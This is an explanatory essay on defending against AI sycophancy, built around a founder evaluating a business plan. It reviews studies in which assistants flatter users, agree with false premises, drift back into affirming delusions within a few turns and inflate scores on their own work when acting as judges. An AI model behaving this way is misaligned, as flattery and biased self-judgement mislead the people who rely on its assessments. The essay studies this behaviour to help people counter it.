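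Zhi and colleagues found that people given 30 minutes wrote better essays if they started alone than if they had the chatbot from the start. With 10 minutes, the result was reversed. Participants' assessments of their own critical thinking barely differed between conditions, so they probably couldn't tell which arrangement had helped them. The researchers did not ask anyone to write down a verdict or criteria, but the result is a reason for caution about both defences, because a founder with only a few minutes may do better to start with the assistant.

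### Asking a question instead of stating a belief

An assistant can adjust its answer to the user's opinion only if it can tell what that opinion is. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested how the wording of a message affects sycophancy. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medicine, then wrote ten versions of each that were not questions. These versions differed in how certain the user sounded, whether they used "I believe" or "the user believes", and whether they affirmed or denied the claim. Two LLM judges scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy.

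Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, and replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher on average. Among these other versions, plain statements produced the least sycophancy, statements of belief produced more, and statements of conviction produced the most. "I believe" also produced more sycophancy than "the user believes". The founder would therefore do better to ask "Will enough people pay for a knife-sharpening subscription?" than to write "I am convinced that people will pay for this."

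The researchers also tried turning the user's statement into a question before a model answered it. In one version, a single model rephrased the message and then replied. In the other, one model rephrased it and passed only the question to a second model. Both worked substantially better than an instruction not to be sycophantic, and the two-model version worked best, probably because the second model never saw the original statement, whereas a single model can still see the user's conviction when it replies.

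Both LLM judges found that questions produced less sycophancy, but the choice of judge had a large effect on the scores, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The three models are now more than a year old, and GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than the other two. The researchers used single, invented messages on matters with no clear correct answer, so the results may not hold in a long conversation.

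A business plan is harder to rephrase than a single belief because it is mostly confident claims. Adding a question at the end leaves those claims in place. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added "What do you think?" after a user's contribution, excess praise became more common. The founder could ask the AI to turn her main claims into questions, then paste only the questions into a new conversation. That might get her a fairer answer about demand or novelty, but she can't find out whether the plan is clear without showing it to a reader.

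A question can also assume the answer she wants. "How strong is the demand for this service?" assumes there is some, so "Is there demand for this service?" is safer. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) studied this kind of wording, called presuppositional framing, and found sycophancy across six models and three sets of prompts.

Neutral wording protects the scores, and it might also get her fairer advice about the weights if she asks which criteria matter. But she can still ignore both. She could ask a neutral question about demand, receive a discouraging answer and decide that novelty matters instead.

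### Telling the assistant to be critical

An instruction to be critical is easier still, since the founder can save one and paste it into every conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares other methods with two such instructions, one mild and one firm. The mild one is to avoid being overly agreeable and to point out problems gently. The firm one is to treat a user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree" and not to change an answer merely because the user objects.

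The effect of such instructions seems to depend on the model. An instruction to put accuracy first helped in Naveed and Fain's test, at least with texts the user liked. But *SWAYed by False Premises* found that an explicit instruction against sycophancy made a Llama model agree with users more. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected, disagreeing with the user's stance more than they would have without it. A founder who adds such an instruction therefore doesn't know whether it will help.

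The effect can also wear off. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), chatbots talked with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. A model told at the fourth turn to be honest pushed back, but within a few turns it was affirming the beliefs again. The same models correctly criticised the same claims outside the conversation. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier agreement influences its later replies, but hasn't tested this explanation. The tests were small and mostly used Claude Haiku 5.5, and delusions are very different from optimistic business plans. Even so, the results suggest that the founder should ask for criticism in a new conversation instead of partway through a friendly one.

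A harsher assistant isn't necessarily more discerning. Suppose the instruction lowers every score, and therefore the overall score, by 1.5 points. The competitor's plan, which scored 7.0 under the founder's original criteria, would then fail with 5.5, the same score a fair judge gives her own plan. If she sees only her own result, she can't tell whether the assistant found a weakness or became stricter. Scoring the competitor's plan under the same instruction would help her tell the difference.

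### Hiding whose work it is

The founder can also withhold the information that makes flattery possible. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a similar defence in which a model, before deciding, can consult a copy of itself that doesn't receive the biasing information. In the bias-correction tests, both models mostly deferred to the copy, which brought their decisions into line with those of a model that had never seen the information.

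The same work treats sycophancy as a failure to ignore who the user is and what the user believes. To study it, the researchers wrote 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees, inheritance and parental custody. They always gave the model both parties' accounts in full, so that a detail missing from one account couldn't explain its decision.

To do the blinding by hand, the founder can switch off the assistant's memory, open a new conversation, remove her name from the plan and ask about it without saying whose it is. She doesn't need to pretend that a stranger wrote it, because denying authorship made little difference to the feedback in Naveed and Fain's test.

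She also has to hide her enthusiasm, which biased the feedback in that test even more than claiming authorship did. Her circumstances may matter less. In Luthra's tests, removing emotional content from the conversation or stating the user's seniority had no clear effect on the feedback, though each result comes from a few runs on one model.

Hiding authorship won't remove every kind of leniency. An assistant that praises nearly all work will praise an anonymous plan too, and a plan written as a sales pitch may suggest that its author is the one asking. The assistant also loses information that could improve its advice, such as how much money the founder can afford to lose.

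She can check whether her own assistant judges a plan differently when it knows the plan is hers. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses the Syco-Bench benchmark, which includes a test of how much a model favours a user's idea over somebody else's. She could paste in her plan and the competitor's as "Plan A" and "Plan B" and ask which is stronger, then repeat the request in a new conversation and say which one is hers. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so she would need to run each version several times.

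If she hides her authorship successfully, she should stop adjusting the assistant's scores for flattery. Suppose she usually subtracts a point because she expects the scores to be that much too high. If the assistant gives the anonymous plan an uninflated 6 for demand, subtracting a point would make her score of 5 too low.

### Choosing between them

The quick defences and written criteria mostly solve different problems. Even if an anonymous plan gets honest scores, the founder can change her weights or pass mark. If she fixes those in advance, an assistant that knows her hopes can still inflate the scores.

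If the founder has only a few minutes, her best option is probably to ask a neutral question anonymously in a new conversation. This removes many of the cues an assistant would otherwise respond to, and it doesn't depend on the assistant following an instruction not to flatter. Written criteria are harder to justify for a routine email than for an expensive decision where the user has a strong reason to want a particular answer, as the founder does.

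| Defence | What it protects | Evidence in AI feedback | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a verdict first | Scores, if she records one for each criterion | When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct answers from 8% to 27% (Buçinca and colleagues), but the AI did not flatter anyone | Some minutes of thought, and a risk of entrenching a mistake |
| Asking a neutral question | Scores | Sycophancy was 24 percentage points lower for questions (UK AISI), in single messages | Seconds for one claim, but hard to do for a whole plan |
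| Telling the assistant to be critical | Scores, unreliably | Removed about two thirds of the bias toward texts the user liked (Naveed and Fain), but backfired in some models (*SWAYed by False Premises*) | Seconds, and a risk of unfair criticism |
| Hiding whose work it is | Scores | Claiming authorship made feedback more positive in 79.5% of comparisons (Naveed and Fain) | A few minutes, and less personal advice |
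| Written criteria | Weights and pass mark, and scores where the rubric's levels are checkable | No trial with users; rubrics make LLM judges more consistent, but their resistance to flattery is untested | An hour or more, and a risk of locking in a poor standard |

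## A procedure for using written criteria, and a trial to test it

The evidence on hiring, preregistration, automated grading and flattery suggests the procedure below, which the founder could follow in order. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Write three to five checkable criteria, with weights and a pass mark, before drafting if possible.
2. Date the list and send someone a copy.
3. Score the draft yourself before any assistant sees it.
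4. In a fresh session, ask for evidence on each criterion without saying what you hope to hear.
5. Compare the assistant's scores with your own, and settle each difference by the evidence.
6. Log any change to the criteria, with its reason.

### The knife-sharpening plan, step by step

Suppose the founder starts again before she has interviewed anyone. She can borrow ideas for her criteria from *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), in which experts scored about 300 product ideas for specificity, technical validity, innovativeness, competitive advantage, need and market size. Her own criteria of demand, clarity and novelty cover most of these. She leaves out technical validity because people already know how to sharpen knives. No experiment shows that three to five is the best number of criteria, but a short list is quicker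 to score and leaves each criterion enough weight to matter.

She chooses the same weights, score descriptions and pass mark as before, and emails the list to a friend on March 2. Then she does her interviews and writes the plan. In April she scores it at 5.5, as before, and notes the evidence for each score.

Next she opens a new conversation with the assistant's memory off, so that nothing carries over from earlier chats. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 people and gave models a profile based on each person's chats. With the profile, excessive agreement in personal advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

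*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) suggests why memory can do more harm than a long conversation. The add-on memory systems tested in the paper save short notes about what the user said and often lose the assistant's corrections. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had only notes from one such system, Mem0. On science questions the figures were 1.1% and 3.5%. The memory built into a commercial assistant may behave differently, but she loses nothing by turning it off.

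She asks about one criterion at a time. For each, the assistant should quote what counts for and against the plan, and only then choose one of the scores she has described. She doesn't mention her hopes, even casually. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work still overturned roughly one in ten of a judge's correct verdicts. More confident remarks overturned more, but in most of those cases the two Claude judges had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the remark. So an assistant's evidence may be sound even when its score isn't, which is a good reason to read the quotations first.

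She also keeps her own scores out of the conversation. When Kapetanovic and colleagues showed an AI judge a wrong earlier label in a classification task from industry, it changed about 10% of its correct answers to match.

Suppose the two sets of scores come out as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Her score | Assistant's score | What she finds when she checks | Settled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
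| Demand | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | The assistant counted a waiting list as deposits | 3 |
| Clarity | 0.2 | 8 | 6 | The plan gives two different monthly prices | 6 |
| Novelty | 0.3 | 8 | 8 | Nothing to settle | 8 |
| Total | | 5.5 | 6.6 | | 5.1 |

She rejects the higher score for demand because a waiting list doesn't meet her description of a 6. She accepts the lower score for clarity because she had missed the conflicting prices. The plan fails with 5.1. If she had kept the higher score on each criterion, the plan would have reached 7.0 and passed, although neither she nor the assistant had passed it. Averaging the two scores would be safer, but would still raise the demand score for a waiting list that doesn't meet her description.

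Another question in the assistant's feedback is who will carry the knives. She phones two couriers, and both refuse to take loose blades. This is the technical problem she left off her list, so she adds a delivery criterion with a weight of 0.1, taken from novelty, and scores it 2. The total becomes 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 4.5. She logs the old weights, the new ones, the date and the couriers' answers, and keeps both totals.

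Her log should also record whether she made the change before or after reading the assistant's reply. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, asks researchers to report when they changed their methods, because a change made after they learn who received which treatment may carry a different risk of bias. But *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* points out that departing from a plan can make a test more severe as well as less, and the delivery criterion makes hers harder to pass. Her entries need to be precise. *Comparing dream to reality* found it hard to tell which decisions researchers had made in advance, even with their plans available.

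### Showing the assistant the criteria

The procedure has the founder show the assistant her criteria. This choice is debatable, but *FeedEval* (2026) offers some evidence for it. The researchers gave a model an essay with the marking criteria, a human marker's score or both, and had an automated evaluator compare the resulting feedback. The criteria alone produced the most helpful feedback for 50% of essays, and the score alone for 9%. But the criteria alone produced the most valid feedback for only 9%, while the criteria and score together did so for 64%. The founder can't easily provide both, because she has no trained marker's score, and her own score could bias the assistant toward her mistakes.

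The risk of showing the assistant her criteria is that it can praise the plan in her own terms. "Great plan" is easy to discount, but "Your interviews provide strong evidence of demand" sounds like a finding because it uses the word she chose for her most important criterion. Checkable score descriptions limit how much such praise can raise a score, but it can still be persuasive.

If she withholds the criteria, the assistant can't tailor its praise to them, and it may raise something she left out, as it did with the couriers. But it may also write a page about her marketing and nothing about demand. She would then have to match its comments to her criteria herself, and her judgment could be biased because she wants the plan to pass.

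No published study appears to have compared how the two choices affect flattery. A reasonable compromise is a first conversation in which she asks what an investor would need to know, without showing the criteria, followed by separate conversations in which she shows the score descriptions. She keeps the weights and the pass mark to herself throughout. There is also some evidence that she should add up the total herself. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that identified an essential requirement both answers had failed, then chose between them by counting how many items each had met.

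### Letting the assistant write the criteria

The founder should be wary of using criteria written by an assistant. For *RubricBench*, annotators wrote criteria for 1,147 pairs of answers after reading the request but not the answers. Seven models then tried to pick the answer people preferred. They were right 39% to 57% of the time with no criteria, 47% to 60% with criteria they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% with the annotators' criteria.

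In one example, a user asked for Java code to translate every database query from one system to another. The human-written criteria required the answer to say that this was unrealistic. The model's criteria required particular software libraries, and so favoured an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything. A founder could end up with a similar list that requires a five-year forecast and a competitor table but not a paying customer.

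The researchers chose pairs in which the worse answer often looked better, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday use. People also don't always write better criteria than automated methods do. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that its own automated method significantly outperformed human-written criteria for research questions. The objection to having the founder's assistant write the criteria is that, if it has seen her plan, it can write criteria that suit the plan, and she will have no independent standard to help her notice.

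An assistant that helped write the plan shouldn't check it either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested language models as judges, using criteria that a program could verify. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model, although its judgments were right 97% of the time overall. A majority vote among models from five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

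### When an hour of preparation isn't worth it

The procedure pays for itself if

p × L > c

where L is what a wrong decision would cost, p is the chance that the criteria prevent it, and c is the value of the user's time. Nobody has measured p. If it were 2% and the founder stood to lose $20,000, the hour would be worth $400 to her. For an email about a $50 refund, the same 2% would make it worth a dollar.

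The email experiment also suggests there is little to gain when stakes are low. More candid feedback made no detectable difference to the final drafts of Naveed and Fain's participants, so written criteria probably wouldn't have helped much either.

Written criteria are also a poor fit for early brainstorming, for a different reason. Someone listing twenty business ideas isn't yet deciding whether to spend money on any of them, and nearly all of them would score badly on a demand criterion because she hasn't interviewed anyone. She can write her criteria when she picks an idea to develop.

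A novice who has never run a business may not know what a good plan needs, and may give half the weight to a logo. She would do better to borrow a list of criteria from someone with experience. If she can't find one, she could ask an assistant that hasn't seen her plan to write one. The models in *RubricBench* did somewhat better with their own criteria than with none, though GPT-5.1 improved only from 51.5% to 54.6%.

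### A trial of the defence

A trial could test the central claim that writing criteria before consulting an assistant helps people judge their own work more accurately. Each participant would write a one-page proposal for a small business or a local project. At the end, participants could enter their proposals for a prize, but entering would cost them part of their payment, so they could lose money by believing undeserved praise.

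After the first draft, half the participants would write criteria, weights and a pass mark. The other half would spend the same time writing something neutral, such as a description of their journey to work, so that the groups wouldn't differ in effort or delay. Half of each group would then discuss the draft with an ordinary assistant, and half with a more sycophantic one. Participants who had written criteria would see them again after the conversation. Everyone would rate how ready their draft was, from 0 to 10, before revising it.

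Participants in the trial would write their criteria after the draft, although the procedure recommends writing them earlier. If they wrote them first, their drafts might improve, and the researchers couldn't easily separate better work from better judgement. The drawback is that people could shape their criteria to suit the draft, so a disappointing result wouldn't rule out a benefit from writing them sooner. The assistant wouldn't see anyone's criteria, because if it did, the two groups would differ in the feedback they received as well as in their preparation.

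The two assistants should differ only in sycophancy, whereas Naveed and Fain's also differed in tone. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this by giving its assistants identical instructions on tone, formatting and style. The researchers should also run a pilot to check that the sycophantic version is more generous about people's drafts. In Naveed and Fain's feedback test, a user's stated liking for a text swayed the strongly sycophantic version slightly less often than the ordinary one, so an ordinary assistant may already be swayed so often that there is little room for an increase.

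The main outcome would be the gap

g = participant's rating − average expert rating of the same draft

where the experts don't know which group a draft came from. A large positive gap means that the participant thinks too well of the work. The experts should be people. Chen and colleagues found that a language model ranked some teaching assistants' feedback differently from human experts even when none of the feedback was its own.

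But experts disagree too. Hirota and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On whether an idea met a real need, agreement among their experts was −0.23 for ideas in language technology and 0.05 for those in materials chemistry. The experts agreed more on which ideas belonged in the top half. Each draft would therefore need several experts, who should also give a yes-or-no judgement on whether it is ready.

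Changes in weights are harder to measure, because asking the neutral group for their weights beforehand would give them the treatment. The researchers could instead ask everyone at the end to weight the same short list of criteria, and calculate

tilt = (w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ) − (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

where w is a participant's weight and e is the experts' score on that criterion. The tilt is positive when someone gives more weight to whatever the draft does well. If experts gave the knife-sharpening plan 3, 8 and 8, the founder's original weights would have a tilt of 5.5 − 6.3 = −0.8, and the weights that favour novelty would have a tilt of 7.0 − 6.3 = +0.7. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so a difference in tilt at the end would show whether writing criteria had kept the weights from shifting.

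To measure the pass mark, the researchers could ask all participants at the end what score a stranger's proposal would need to deserve funding. In the criteria group, they could also compare the final weights and pass mark with the originals. The last outcome is the quality of revision, measured by the change in the experts' score from the first draft to the final one.

Participants might have another AI write their criteria, which would defeat the purpose. In surveys from the summer of 2025, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found signs of AI-written answers from under 10% of respondents on the recruitment site Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It found none among Prolific respondents who had been asked not to use AI. Agents that can operate a browser have since become common, so researchers running the trial should record keystrokes as well as ask participants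 not to use AI.

### How many people it needs

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, gives the formulas. Let N be the total number of participants, σ the standard deviation of the gap and δ the true effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of the 1.96 needed to reach the significance threshold and the 0.84 needed for 80% of results to exceed it.

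The standard error of a difference between two equal groups is 2σ/√N, so

N = (2 × 2.8 × σ/δ)² = (5.6/0.3)² ≈ 350

for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. That would be enough to test whether criteria help on average across the two assistants.

The trial also asks whether criteria help more against the sycophantic assistant. This is an interaction, a difference between two differences. It compares four groups, each half the size, so its standard error is 4σ/√N and

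N = (4 × 2.8 × σ/δ)² = (11.2/0.3)² ≈ 1,400

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives the same fourfold increase in sample size for studies that test whether a second factor makes an effect disappear. The required sample grows quickly as the effect gets smaller.

| True effect, in standard deviations | People needed for a two-group difference | People needed for an interaction |
|---|---|---|
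| 0.5 | 130 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 350 | 1,400 |
| 0.2 | 780 | 3,100 |
| 0.15 | 1,400 | 5,600 |

An interaction of 0.3 may be optimistic. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, making the assistant more sycophantic changed the gap between opposite-leaning participants by about 0.19 standard deviations. Their outcome was different, but if criteria completely cancelled an effect of that size, the trial would need about 3,500 people. Disagreement among experts also raises the required sample size. If it made up half the variance in g, an underlying effect of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.21, and the trial would need 2,800 people instead of 1,400.

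Researchers often reduce the number of participants they need by also measuring the outcome before the treatment. In this trial, participants would rate their drafts before the conversation. But recording a verdict first is a rival defence to writing criteria, and every participant would then be using it.

Recruiting 1,400 people is feasible, since Cheng and colleagues had 1,604 participants in two of their experiments on sycophancy. Getting enough of the experts' time would be harder. If three experts each spent five minutes on every first and final draft, they would need 700 hours in total (1,400 × 2 × 3 × 5 minutes).

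### Results that would count against the defence

The researchers should say in advance which results would count as failure. The clearest failure would be an average gap that is the same whether or not people wrote criteria. With 1,400 participants, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.1 standard deviations either side of the estimate. An estimated difference near zero would therefore rule out all but a small benefit, for which it would be hard to recommend an hour's work.

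The gap could also shrink because writing criteria made people harsher without making them better judges, so that they rated good and bad drafts lower by the same amount. The researchers should therefore check whether these participants' ratings follow the experts' ratings more closely, and whether the participants still enter the strong proposals for the prize.

The weights and pass marks could also hold steady while the gap stays just as wide. That would mean flattery affects the verdict mostly through the scores, which the commitment doesn't protect. Checkable score descriptions might still help, but they would need their own trial.

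If criteria narrowed the gap equally with both assistants, they would be useful, but perhaps only against people's fondness for their own work. The ordinary assistant flatters too, so comparing the four groups couldn't show whether criteria also counter flattery. Adding two groups that consulted no assistant would help, as it did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

The strongest evidence against the procedure would be that people who wrote criteria made worse revisions or showed a wider gap. They might ignore good advice about anything missing from their lists, or trust an inflated verdict more because they had calculated it themselves. The founder would then do better to use her hour for more interviews.
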